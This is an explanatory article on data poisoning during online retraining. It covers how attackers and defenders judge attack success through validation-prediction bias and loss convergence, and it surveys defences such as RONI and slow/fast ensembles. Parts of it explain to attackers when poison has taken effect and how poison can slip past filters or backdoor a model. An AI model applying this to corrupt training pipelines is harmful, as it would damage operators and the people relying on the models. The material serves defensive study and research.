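# Judging whether data poisoning has worked during online retraining: validation predictions, loss convergence and the threshold epsilon

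## Online retraining, poisoning and the two checks

Online retraining means repeatedly updating a deployed machine-learning model on new data as they arrive, one batch or one round at a time. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues explain that an attacker may want the model to perform worse in general, make a particular mistake, or respond to a hidden trigger.

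A model that keeps learning from outsiders' data gives such an attacker repeated chances to poison it. Both the attacker and the defender then need a way to tell whether the poisoning has worked, and they commonly look for two signs. The first is that the model's predictions on held-out data have become biased. The second is that its loss, the number that training reduces, has stopped changing by more than a small threshold, written ε (epsilon). Both are easy to measure, but what each one proves is less clear and depends on which data was used and who took the measurement.

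### One round of retraining

A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. At round t the deployed model has parameters θ(t). A new batch of data arrives, and the operator computes the loss L, a single number for how far the model's predictions on that batch lie from the recorded right answers, or labels. For numerical predictions a common choice is half the squared error, ½(prediction − label)², averaged over the batch. The update is then

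θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters toward lower loss. The learning rate η sets the step size. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) uses exactly this update with the half-squared loss. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) uses a version with an extra term that penalises large parameters.

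The operator then tests the new model on a validation set, labelled data kept out of training, and either deploys it or keeps the old model in service. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described one such round for its Composer model. The company distils billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version into reward signals. It then computes new values for all the model's weights, checks the updated model for significant regressions on its evaluation suites, and deploys it if the results are good. The round takes about five hours. Composer learns from rewards rather than labels, but the order of the steps is the same.

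The operator computes gradients from the training data and uses the validation data only to evaluate the model after each round. Test data are a further labelled set that the operator leaves alone until a final assessment, because picking models by their validation results round after round tends to favour models that look a little better on the validation set than they really are. Validation and test sets both give only estimates of the error that matters, which is the error on everything the model will meet. The distribution of that data is generally unknown, so Wang and Chaudhuri have their attacker estimate the error on a separate validation set.

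In offline training, the operator fits a model to a fixed data set, and the result is the model that minimizes the loss on that set plus any penalty. Wang and Chaudhuri point out that in online training the order of the data also matters, and that changing one example affects every later set of parameters.

How long old data keep their influence depends on the learning rate. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a very simple detector that keeps a running mean of past traffic and flags anything further than a fixed radius from it. If each new point gets weight 1/n and n grows as data accumulate, later points move the mean less, and the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the mean has to move. If n is held constant, the number grows only linearly. When n starts at 100 and the attacker supplies all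 the new data, moving the mean three radii takes at least 1,909 points with a growing n and 300 with a constant n. Operators may still prefer a constant n, because with a growing n the mean adapts poorly when legitimate traffic changes.

A shrinking learning rate is not always safe, though. Wang and Chaudhuri studied an attacker who can choose which examples in the stream to alter, and found that learners with rapidly decaying rates were more susceptible. This is probably because the early steps are large and the later steps are too small for clean data to undo the early ones. Kloft and Laskov's attacker, by contrast, starts only after the detector has learned from its first n points.

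### Why outsiders supply the data

Operators retrain because the incoming data change. When the change has natural causes, it is called drift. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes a ByteDance recommendation system, reports that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. The system therefore keeps training after deployment. A log records what users click and like, and a joining program pairs each action with the features of the request that led to it to make a labelled training example. The training servers process these examples as they arrive and, at intervals on the order of a minute, send updated parameters to the servers that answer users.

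In this kind of online retraining, the label is whatever the user did, so anyone who can use the service can write labels. There are usually too many to check by hand. For example, Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on whether users accept or reject its suggestions.

Threat detection is vulnerable in the same way, and the outsiders include the attackers the model is supposed to catch. Detectors need new indicators of compromise, the traces analysts use to recognise an intrusion, because threats keep evolving. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues note in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) that operators collect these indicators from platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can submit their own. They argue that the need for regular updates makes poisoning easier. In their other example, from medicine,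 someone who controls a few devices could send false sensor readings to a model that adjusts treatment for many patients.

An attacker does not need to break into anything to poison the training data. Kloft and Laskov describe an attacker who can add to the training data by sending new traffic but cannot rewrite what is already there. *WAPP* (2026), which concerns a web firewall that learns from live traffic which requests to accept, therefore counts the training population as part of the attack surface.

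Repeated retraining makes the poisoning problem worse. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, stress that the attacker may watch how earlier poison affects the learner and adjust later poison in response, which is impossible in a one-off training run. Slow poisoning may also go unnoticed for too long, a risk that *Online AutoML* (2026) describes for models that learn from streams of device data. Some continually trained models also keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples reused in later updates. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) identifies the buffer as a natural target because one mislabelled example there damages the model at every later update.

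### The two checks

The first check is for bias in the new model's predictions. Bias here means a systematic shift, not necessarily unfairness to any group. After a retraining round, someone runs the model on the validation set and subtracts the true label from each prediction. Errors scattered in both directions are normal, but errors that lean one way indicate bias. For example, a detector may score everything as a little safer than it is, or a recommender may overrate one seller's goods. The predictions can also be compared with those of a reference model, which is the model that the same training would have produced without the poison, or the best available stand-in for it.

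The second check concerns change. Someone computes a loss after each round and asks whether

|L(t+1) − L(t)| < ε

The procedure counts as finished when the inequality holds. The threshold ε is a small positive number that someone has to choose. Rules of this form are common in numerical optimisation, and Jagielski and colleagues use one to stop their search for damaging data points.

The formula doesn't specify which data the loss L is computed on. The operator can use the incoming batch, which contains the poison, or the validation set, which should not. During an attack the model is learning to fit the poison, so the two losses can behave quite differently. A claim that the loss has converged is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data used.

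Neither check's formula includes the attack goal, the change in behaviour that the attacker wanted, so attackers and defenders who use the checks have to infer the state of the attack. Bias in the validation predictions suggests that the poison has had an effect, and a flat loss suggests that the effect has stopped growing. This could help an attacker decide when to stop, which matters because Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues both penalise the attacker for every alteration. A defender who sees both signs might open an investigation, while one who watches only the loss might mistake the flat curve for healthy training and do nothing.

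### What each side can see

The defender, usually the operator, has the real model, its parameters at every round, the incoming batches and the validation set, but nothing in the data marks which parts are poisoned. The defender therefore does not know the poisoning fraction p, the share of a round's training data that the attacker controls. The defender does not know the true reference model either, because they cannot leave out poisoned data that they have not identified. They can also only guess the goal of the attack.

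An attacker knows the goal and which data are poisoned, but may still be uncertain about p. For example, someone who submits 1,000 fake ratings can only estimate how many honest ratings arrived in the same round, or how many of the fakes got through a filter.

Researchers make widely different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Wang and Chaudhuri assume the attacker knows the entire data stream in order, the training algorithm, its settings and any defences. They concede that this is a strong assumption and defend it partly by arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security. Zhang and colleagues' attacker sees the learner's parameters and the data so far, but not the future data or the distribution that generates the data. Jagielski and colleagues also consider a "black-box" attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the features it uses but not the training data or the trained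 parameters. This attacker collects a substitute data set and trains a substitute model on it.

For a live commercial service, the black-box attacker is usually the realistic one. This attacker can run the checks only on a substitute model, and bias or a flat loss there doesn't establish the same in the real model. Sometimes the substitute will be close. Kloft and Laskov remark that an attacker who listens in on the application that a detector protects can gather approximately the same innocent data as the detector learns from. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result: not knowing the data distribution hinders their attacker less as observations accumulate. When the stream draws from a finite set of items, their bound on this disadvantage falls as 1/√n for n observations, so four times as much data halves it. But their attacker still sees the real model, which the black-box attacker cannot.

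An outside attacker can send inputs to the deployed service and use the predictions it returns for a rough version of the first check. The attacker can't see the operator's loss this way, so they can't run the second check unless the service reveals enough for them to compute a loss on their own data.

### A one-parameter example

A model with a single parameter θ is simple enough to calculate both checks exactly. The model takes no inputs and predicts θ for a quantity whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. Each round uses a large batch in which a fraction p = 0.1 of the values are poison, all equal to a = 5, and the rest are true values.

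The training loss is half the squared error averaged over the batch, so its gradient is θ minus the mean of the batch. (With the full squared error, the gradient would be twice as large and the same learning rate would give steps twice as long.) The honest nine-tenths average 0 and the poisoned tenth averages 5, which makes the batch mean pa = 0.5. The general update from above becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(pa − θ(t))

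with η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0. Put differently, each new θ is nine-tenths of the old one plus 0.05, so the first poisoned round moves the prediction from 0 to 0.05. The starting value is the correct mean, as if the model had finished learning from clean data before the attack began. Margiotta and colleagues stage their attacks in the same way. The reference model, which trains on honest data alone, stays at 0 in every round.

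Kloft and Laskov used the same rule earlier, as a running mean with constant n and η = 1/n, so a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to n = 10. They also study an attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the data, but their attacker places each poisoned point one radius ahead of the current mean, because the detector would reject anything further out. Their poison therefore moves with the model, whereas a stays at 5 in the one-parameter example. The example also updates on a whole batch at a time, while theirs updates on one point, and in a large enough batch the chance variation in the mean is negligible. Margiotta and colleagues use the same large-batch limit to turn a noisy problem into a deterministic one.

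This example assumes that the true values do not drift, the attacker's share never changes and nothing filters the batch. In practice, a careful operator might well clip or discard a value of 5, which lies five standard deviations from the true mean. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner, for example, forces every incoming example into a bounded region before using it. The attacker's 10 per cent share is within the range that researchers usually study, since Jagielski and colleagues report that earlier work rarely considered poisoning rates above 20 per cent. The variance of 1 does not affect the update, but it sets the part of the validation loss that no choice of θ can remove.

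## What it means for poisoning to have worked

Poisoning has worked when the model behaves as the attacker wanted and would not have done so without the poisoning. Models make mistakes for many reasons, including drift and poor training, so a bad model alone is not evidence of a successful attack. The evidence is the difference between the poisoned model and the reference model.

In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on five tasks in sequence. Each task had two new classes of object, and in some runs the researchers corrupted all the training images of the third task. With one training method, the attacked model finished with an accuracy of 18.6 per cent over all ten classes, compared with 18.2 per cent for the same method without poison. The attack hadn't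 lowered overall accuracy. Both models scored poorly because they had forgotten most of the earlier classes.

### Finding a reference model

In an experiment, the researcher has the clean data and can train one model on it and another on the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues include a "null attack", which passes every data point on unchanged, and run it on the same stream as the real attacks. Because chance affects training, even two clean runs can differ a little, so researchers average over several runs (Jagielski and colleagues use five, and Wang and Chaudhuri use eight). A gap between a poisoned and a clean model is evidence that the poisoning worked only if it is larger than the usual gap between two clean models.

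To train twice in this way, the operator of a live service would have to know which data to leave out, and by the time they found out, the old data might be gone. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies a setting in which the learner loses access to each data set once the next one arrives. The service can also change the data it collects. If a poisoned recommender shows people different videos, they click on different videos, so the honest clicks that a clean recommender would have collected don't exist.

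Poisoned data sometimes looks just like the result of a real change in the world. Hu and Duan consider learners that limit how far each update can move the model from its previous state. They prove that if an attacker shifts the data in a fixed share of all tasks, there are problems on which no such learner can guarantee convergence to the right model. This is because a learner that resists the poison must also resist legitimate changes that look the same.

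Operators have to use a substitute for the model that retraining without the poison would have produced, such as a copy saved before the suspected attack. Pawlak and colleagues' proposed defence restores such a copy when it detects poison. But the saved copy hasn't learned from the honest data that arrived since, so comparing the current model with it mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of drift.

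Another stand-in is a model trained on filtered data. Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM algorithm repeatedly fits a regression and keeps only the data points with the smallest errors. In their tests, the resulting model's error was generally within 1 per cent of the clean model's, which would make it a good reference model. But TRIM has to be given the number of poisoned points, which a defender usually doesn't know.

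### Measuring general degradation

If the attacker wants the model to get worse in general, the natural measure is the excess loss:

excess loss at round t = L_val(θ(t)) − L_val(θ_ref(t))

Here L_val is the loss on clean validation data and θ_ref(t) is the reference model after the same number of rounds. In the one-parameter example, the validation loss is ½(θ² + 1) and the reference model stays at θ = 0, so the excess loss is ½θ². A prediction of 0.5 gives an excess loss of 0.125.

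Jagielski and colleagues measured success in regression the same way, as the difference in mean squared error on test data between the poisoned and clean models. They attacked linear models that predicted house prices, loan interest rates and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The poison made up 4 to 20 per cent of the training data, and the attacks raised the error to up to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

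Ratios like this depend heavily on the clean model's error. Adding 0.1 to an error of 0.001 multiplies it about a hundredfold, but adding it to an error of 0.1 only doubles it. The loan models already had a high error before the attack, and the researchers found that their attacks did less well there. The difference between the poisoned and clean errors is a safer measure of damage, but it has to be compared with the range of the values being predicted. The researchers rescaled house prices to run from 0 to 1, and one attack on that data produced a mean squared error of 0.369. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, more than half the range.

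The warfarin results are easier to interpret. According to the paper's introduction, the attack changed 75 per cent of patients' doses by an average of 93.49 per cent. In the table of results, however, 93.49 per cent is the lower quartile, so three quarters of patients had a change of at least that size. The median change was 139.31 per cent, and one patient in ten had a change of at least 358.89 per cent. These figures are for 20 per cent poison and LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. With 8 per cent poison, half of the patients still had their doses changed by about 75 per cent.

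These results, from 2018, come from small linear models trained once on a fixed data set. They show how much damage poison can do to such a model, but not how quickly the damage would build up over rounds of retraining or how long it would last. In a 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still listed gradual poisoning over many learning cycles as a topic for future research. Pawlak and colleagues did follow the damage through a sequence of training stages that same year, but they measured it as lost accuracy in image classification.

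The warfarin figures compare the poisoned model's predictions with the clean model's, while the error figures compare predictions with true values. In ordinary least squares regression, the increase in mean squared error on the clean training data equals the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. The clean model already fits those data as well as any linear model can, so any change in its predictions adds error. On new data, the two measures can differ.

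### Measuring narrower goals

A targeted attack aims at chosen inputs or classes, so its success is measured by the extra error on those alone, which an average over all the data can hide. In another experiment, Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on all ten classes at once and corrupted the images of two. Accuracy on those two classes fell from 93.6 to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on the other eight rose slightly. Overall accuracy fell by only 18.2 percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues define this kind of attack as one that causes specific errors while preserving the other predictions, so a full test of success has to check both.

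A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. The usual measure is its success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker chose, excluding inputs for which that answer is correct. The reference model's rate on the same inputs should then be subtracted. For example, if a poisoned malware filter passes 95 of 100 malicious files that contain the trigger, and the reference model passes 10 of the same 100, the poison accounts for 85 of the 95. A backdoor can succeed even if excess loss on ordinary data stays at zero.

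Zhang and colleagues instead score a backdoor by the model's loss on triggered inputs. This loss is easier to optimise, but it can keep changing even after the model gives the attacker's answer on every triggered input.

An attacker may also want to turn the model into a specific model with parameters θ†. Zhang and colleagues measure success by the distance ‖θ − θ†‖, which is zero when the attacker has succeeded completely. For logistic regression, a model that sorts inputs into two classes, they use the angle between θ and θ† instead, because doubling all the parameters of their model can greatly increase the distance without changing its decisions. Here too, the attack should count as successful only to the extent that the model ends up closer to θ† than the reference model is, because honest data might have moved the model in that direction anyway.

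Each of these measures gives a number, but to judge whether the poisoning worked, the attacker also has to decide how large the change must be and when it must reach that size.

### Convergence is not success

An attack has succeeded when the chosen measure reaches the level that the attacker set. Either the learner's training or the attacker's search can converge without this happening. Training has converged when further rounds hardly change the model. The search has converged when further changes to the planned poison hardly improve the score the attacker is using.

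The search is a separate calculation that an attacker can run before submitting any poison. In Jagielski and colleagues' search, the attacker adjusts one poisoned point, retrains a copy of the model, and moves on to the next point, stopping when the score changes by less than ε from one pass to the next. Training therefore converges many times before the search does. The search doesn't require the real model. When Jagielski and colleagues ran it on substitute data and tested the poison on the real model, the results were usually similar to those of poison designed with the real data, though in one case the error was less than half as large.

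Some searches don't measure damage. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) describes an attack that looks for poison resembling typical members of the class it targets. The search ends when the sample's estimated likelihood under that class changes by no more than 0.00001 between steps, and it never trains a model to test the sample's effect. The resulting samples lie so close together that two of the paper's four defences identified all of them, with no false alarms, on both image data sets tested. Such a search can therefore converge and still produce poison that the operator removes before training.

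The one-parameter example shows how training can converge while the attack fails. Suppose the attacker wants the model to predict at least 0.6. The model's updates shrink toward zero as θ approaches the batch mean of 0.5, so it settles there and never reaches 0.6. The attacker would need a larger share of the data or more extreme values.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in an attacker who optimised every move. Their learner tracked the centres of two clusters of data, starting from −2 and +2. Unaltered data would bring the centres to −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Each round, the attacker incurred one penalty for altering the data point and another for the distance between the model and the target. A "greedy" attacker chose the alteration that minimised the current round's total penalty, and the centres never came close to the target.

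A rough calculation from their settings explains why. The learning rate was 0.01, so altering a point by one unit moved a centre by at most 0.01. When a centre was one unit from its target, the optimal choice for that round was to alter the point by only about 0.1. The clean data moved the centre back several times as far as this alteration moved it towards the target. The greedy attacker solved each round's problem correctly but ignored that altering a point in one round also helps in later rounds.

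An attack can also succeed before training has converged. If the attacker in the one-parameter example only wants a prediction of 0.3, they get it in round 9, when θ reaches 0.306. At that point θ is still changing by about 0.02 per round and has covered only about 60 per cent of the distance to 0.5. An attacker who waited for a plateau would keep adding poison for many more rounds than necessary.

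Finally, an attack can succeed temporarily. If the attacker stops after round 20, θ has reached 0.439, and each clean round then reduces it by a tenth. The prediction drops below 0.3 in round 24. The attacker met the goal for 15 rounds, but someone who looked only at round 100 would find an almost perfectly clean model.

### When the damage is counted

In a stream, the same attack can count as a success or a failure depending on when someone measures it. Wang and Chaudhuri capture this with two objectives. In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises f(w_T), where w_T is the model at the end of the stream and f is the damage, such as the share of wrong classifications. This suits a model that people use only after training on the stream ends. In the fully-online setting, the attacker maximises the sum of f(w_t) over all rounds, because people use every version of the model.

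Neither objective subtracts the reference model's error. On a fixed stream, that error is the same whatever poison the attacker picks, so leaving it out does not affect the choice of attack. It does matter when reporting how much damage the attack did.

The choice of objective can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The table compares two attackers in the one-parameter example, one who poisons the first 20 of 100 rounds and one who poisons the last 20.

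| Poisoned rounds | Excess loss after round 100 | Excess loss summed over all 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | almost 0 | 1.46 |
| 81 to 100 | 0.096 | 1.05 |

The late attack does more damage at the end because no clean data follow to undo it, but the early attack does more damage in total because its effects continue after the poison stops.

Wang and Chaudhuri saw the same pattern when their attacks selected which examples to alter in streams of 400. With a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, the altered examples were concentrated at the end of the stream when only the final model counted. When every model counted, they shifted towards the beginning, although they were more spread out on some image data. With a rapidly shrinking learning rate, they were concentrated at the beginning in both settings. Wang and Chaudhuri also found that the final model may be easier to attack,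 and suspect this is because it depends heavily on relatively few examples.

For a service that deploys every update, the sum is usually the better measure of harm. But neither the sum nor the final result matters to an attacker who only needs a detector to miss a single intrusion. One bad round is enough, as long as the attacker knows which round it is.

Zhang and colleagues also count damage over time, but they include what the attack costs. They treat poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle, in which the attacker tries to minimise the expected value of

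J = Σ γ^t [λ · (distance from the goal at round t) + (cost of altering the data at round t)]

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the cost. The discount factor γ makes later rounds count for less. With γ at 0.99, the value used in the experiments, a round 100 rounds away counts 37 per cent as much as the current one. This rewards attackers who reach the goal early and stay there.

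In the two-cluster experiment, the total score J over 500 rounds, where lower is better for the attacker, was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for the greedy attacker. Two attackers that took future rounds into account scored 1,265 and 1,267, and a hypothetical attacker that knew all the future data scored 1,256. The successful attackers made large changes at first to bring the model close to the target, then needed only smaller ones to hold it there. J can't replace a direct check of whether the attack met its goal, because it combines damage to the model with the size of the attacker's changes. An attacker could therefore improve J by making smaller changes that leave the model slightly further from the target.

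Hu and Duan sum the damage over tasks rather than over successive versions of the model, because their attacker wants the current model to do badly on all the tasks it has met so far. Their measure, excess risk, compares the model with the best single model for all those tasks, so even a clean learner usually has some. They point out that neither side can calculate excess risk in practice, because nobody knows the true distributions behind the tasks. Their attacker therefore has to optimise an approximation.

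The reference model also changes over time. In one of Pawlak and colleagues' runs, which used a different training method from the one that finished at 18 per cent, they corrupted one of the two classes in the third task. Immediately afterwards, the attacked model's accuracy on that task was 45.8 per cent, 21.4 points below the clean model's 67.2 per cent. By the end of the sequence, the gap was only 8.3 points. The attacked model's accuracy had fallen further, to 41.9 per cent, but the clean model had forgotten even more and was down to 50.2 per cent. Over all ten classes, the attacked model still finished 14.5 points behind, so an attacker who wanted general degradation had succeeded, while one who cared only about the third task had lost most of their advantage.

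## Measuring bias in validation predictions

Even without knowing the attacker's goal or having a true reference model, a defender can check after each retraining round whether the new model's predictions on the validation set lean in one direction. The defender can do this in several ways, which suit different kinds of attack.

### Four measurements

Suppose the validation set has n examples, where y_i is the true label of example i and ŷ_i(t) is the model's prediction after round t. For numerical predictions, the basic measurement is the mean signed error:

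B(t) = (1/n) Σ (ŷ_i(t) − y_i)

In an unbiased model, B(t) stays near zero. In the one-parameter example, it equals θ(t) apart from sampling noise. This measurement suits attacks that push predictions in one direction, such as an attempt to lower a detector's risk scores. It can miss an attack that raises some predictions and lowers others. If a recommender overrates one seller's goods and underrates a rival's, the operator has to calculate each seller's mean to detect the bias.

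For a classifier, the closest equivalent is the rate at which the model predicts each class c:

R_c(t) = (examples that the model assigns to class c) / n

The operator compares how often the model predicts class c with how often it did so before the retraining round, or with the true share of class c. If a spam filter starts marking more of the same messages as spam, someone may be trying to block legitimate mail. But the rates stay the same if an attack moves as many examples into a class as out of it. For example, a model that starts to label 50 cats as dogs and 50 dogs as cats still predicts each class as often as before.

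Attackers can exploit this weakness deliberately. Suppose half of an image generator's portraits show glasses and half show a smile, independently, so that each of the four combinations makes up 25 per cent. An attack might raise the shares with both features and with neither to 35 per cent each, and cut the other two to 15 per cent each. Half of the portraits would still show glasses and half would still show a smile, but the two features would now tend to occur together. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) changed associations in this way in two image generators while each feature's overall rate held steady. To detect such a change, a defender would need to know how often every pair of features normally occurs together, and 40 features make 780 pairs.

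In a classifier, the operator can find swaps by counting errors class by class. If the validation set has n_c examples of class c, the per-class error and the confusion from class c to class k are

E_c(t) = (examples of class c that the model gets wrong) / n_c

C_c→k(t) = (examples of class c that the model assigns to class k) / n_c

Confusion rates between pairs of classes are useful for detecting attacks on a chosen class, and a large rise in one rate may indicate what the attacker wanted. But measuring them splits the validation set into small groups and produces many numbers to test. Ten classes have 90 possible confusions, so if each test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, an unpoisoned model will produce four or five false alarms on average.

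The last measurement compares the model with another model on the same inputs, and doesn't need labels. The disagreement rate is

D(t) = (examples on which the two models predict different classes) / n

For numerical predictions, the operator averages the difference between the two predictions instead. Disagreement can reveal any attack that changes predictions on the validation inputs, including one meant to turn the model into a specific other model. It does not show whether the change is harmful, because training on clean data changes predictions too. Accuracy can't change by more than D(t), and it may not change at all if the new model corrects as many errors as it introduces.

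The result also depends on which model the operator compares the current one with. In the one-parameter example, the model differs from the previous model by 0.05 in round 1 and by less than 0.007 in round 20. Over the same rounds, its difference from the reference model grows from 0.05 to 0.439. An operator who compares only successive models sees smaller and smaller changes even though the bias is growing.

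An attack on one particular input may leave all four measurements unchanged unless that input is in the validation set. The same goes for a backdoor if no validation input contains the trigger. In both cases, the defender can detect the attack from these measurements only if it has side effects on other inputs in the validation set.

### Why bias can appear before the loss reacts

A model that has finished learning from clean data sits close to the lowest point of its validation loss, where the slope of the loss is zero. If poison then moves a parameter by a small amount δ, the predictions change in proportion to δ, but the loss changes only in proportion to δ². In the one-parameter example, the mean squared error is 1 + θ². A shift of 0.1 changes every prediction by 0.1 and raises this loss from 1 to 1.01. (This is the full squared error, twice the loss that the model trains on. Halving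 it would halve the noise as well, so the sample sizes below would be the same.)

How many validation points does it take to notice the shift? The average of n independent measurements with variance σ² has a standard error of σ/√n. A one-sided test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate sounds the alarm when the average lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its normal value. To pass that line 80 per cent of the time, the true average must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. The true change Δ must therefore be about 2.49σ/√n, which gives

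n ≈ 6.18 σ²/Δ²

For the signed error, Δ is 0.1 and σ² is 1, so the test needs about 620 points.

For the loss, Δ is only 0.01. If the true values are normally distributed, the squared errors have a variance of 2 before the shift and 2.04 after it. With a variance of 2.04, the formula gives about 126,000 points, even when the operator knows the clean loss exactly.

The operator can do much better by calculating the loss of the old and new models on the same points. For a true value y, the difference between the two squared errors is

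(y − 0.1)² − y² = 0.01 − 0.2y

Its average is still 0.01, but most of the noise has cancelled out, leaving a variance of 0.04. The test therefore now needs only about 2,500 points.

The last column of the table shows when an operator with only 620 validation points would have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the attack, if the old model predates the poisoning.

| Measurement | Points needed to detect a shift of 0.1 | First round with 80% power, using 620 points |
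|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | 620 | 3 |
| Loss of old and new models on the same points | 2,500 | 5 |
| Loss against a known baseline | 126,000 | about 15 |

The gap widens for smaller shifts. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes four times as many points with the signed error or the paired comparison of losses, but about 16 times as many, or two million, with the loss against a baseline.

The operator could also subtract the old model's predictions from the new model's, without using the labels. In this example the difference is exactly 0.1 at every point, so a single input is enough to detect it. In a real model the difference varies between inputs, so the operator needs a sample, but label noise still has no effect. Estimating the signed error takes more data because it involves determining whether the new predictions are too high or too low, which is harder than detecting a change.

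All this assumes that the model starts with no bias. If it had been predicting 0.05 too low, a poisoned shift of 0.1 would leave it 0.05 too high. The loss would not change, but the signed error would go from −0.05 to +0.05. If it had been predicting 0.05 too high, the same shift would raise the loss by 0.02, twice as much as from an unbiased start. An attack that scatters errors evenly in both directions raises the loss while the mean signed error stays at zero, so the operator needs to track both measures.

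The calculation is also for a single one-sided test. Detecting shifts in either direction requires about 785 points instead of 620, and repeating the test every round raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

### An attack on two digits

A per-class measurement has a similar advantage over the total error when an attack affects only part of the data. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise handwritten digits and updated it on batches of 32 images. They then poisoned 10 per cent of the incoming data to make the classifier confuse sixes and nines. The error between the two digits rose from 12 to 25 per cent. The total error changed much less because the attack did not involve the other eight digits.

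As a rough calculation, suppose that the 12 and 25 per cent are shares of all the images of sixes and nines, and that these images make up a fifth of the data. The attack then raises the overall error by only about 2.6 percentage points. With the same 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power, an operator needs about 1,000 images to detect that rise if the overall error also starts at 12 per cent. To detect the rise from 12 to 25 per cent in the two digits, the operator needs about 48 images of them, which a validation set of 240 images would contain.

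Collinge and colleagues tested two defences. One rejects suspicious examples before the model learns from them. For an incoming image x with label y, the current model calculates the probability f_y(x) that the label is right, and the learner skips the image if

f_y(x) < β

β is set to 0.1, the probability of guessing the right digit out of ten at random. An image of a six labeled "nine" would normally fail this test, because a working model gives that label a very low probability. Since the rule is applied to each example's label, it can catch an attack on one class that hardly changes the overall error.

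In the experiment, the rule completely removed the effect of the attack and did no harm when there was no attacker. But the attacker had not designed the poison to get past the rule. Collinge and colleagues expect the rule to work against aggressive attacks and to force attackers into subtler, more persistent ones. The rule uses the current model to assess the data, so that model must already be fairly stable. If some poison gets through and makes the model more likely to classify a six as a nine, similar poison will pass more easily later. Raising β would reject more poison, but it would also reject more of the unfamiliar legitimate examples that a model needs to adapt to drift.

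Their other defence keeps two classifiers running on the same stream, a fast one with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slow one with a rate of 0.0001. The system combines their outputs:

prediction = λ · (fast classifier) + (1 − λ) · (slow classifier)

After each update, the method adjusts the weight λ to reduce the combined loss on 200 clean validation samples. The researchers kept λ between 0.08 and 0.92 so that it could respond quickly when conditions changed.

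Before the attack, λ was 0.92 and the fast classifier dominated. The researchers then poisoned 17 per cent of the data to raise the overall error, and λ gradually fell to 0.08, so the slow classifier dominated instead. They report that λ returned to 0.92 once the fast classifier had recovered.

The slow classifier in effect stands in for the reference model. In the one-parameter example, a model with a learning rate of 0.0001 would need about 1,050 poisoned rounds to acquire the 0.05 bias that the fast model acquires in one. Unlike a saved copy, the slow classifier also keeps learning from honest data, though very slowly. The weight λ is based on a comparison of the two classifiers' losses on the same 200 points, so it is a running version of the paired comparison above.

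With so few points, the comparison works best against heavy damage. In the one-parameter example, a paired test on 200 points has 80 per cent power only for shifts of about 0.35 or more. An attack on two digits would affect only about 40 of the 200 samples, and the researchers did not report testing the defence against such an attack. They described their results as preliminary. Outdated validation samples could also lower λ, so a fall in λ does not prove an attack. The researchers suggest validating on the most recent training data instead, but during an attack those data would include the poison.

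### Testing the effect of each example

A defender can also use held-out data to test an example before the model trains on it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed a method called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam and which of legitimate mail. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example weekly, on the mail it receives. Their attacker sends spam that contains a huge number of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate these words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages. The attack barely changes how the filter treats spam, so almost all the errors it causes are on legitimate mail.

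To test a message Q, RONI draws a small training set T of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail. It trains one filter on T and another on T plus Q, and counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. It does this five times, with new samples each time, and averages the results. If the average increase in errors is large enough, the operator leaves Q out of the training data.

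Nelson and colleagues tried the method on 105 attack messages of seven types and 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused a drop of more than 4.4. Any cut-off between the two figures therefore caught every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam.

The method depends on very small training sets. One message added to 20 makes up almost 5 per cent of the data, whereas its effect in an inbox of 10,000 would be very hard to measure. But harmless messages also have large effects in such a small set. A single ordinary spam message could make the filter misclassify more than four of the legitimate messages, which made up about 25 of the 50 used for validation.

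Nelson and colleagues also tried correcting the bias after training. SpamBayes scores each message and uses fixed cut-offs to classify it as legitimate, unsure or spam. The attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so the researchers used half of the training data to choose new cut-offs. The filter then no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1 per cent of the training messages came from the attacker.

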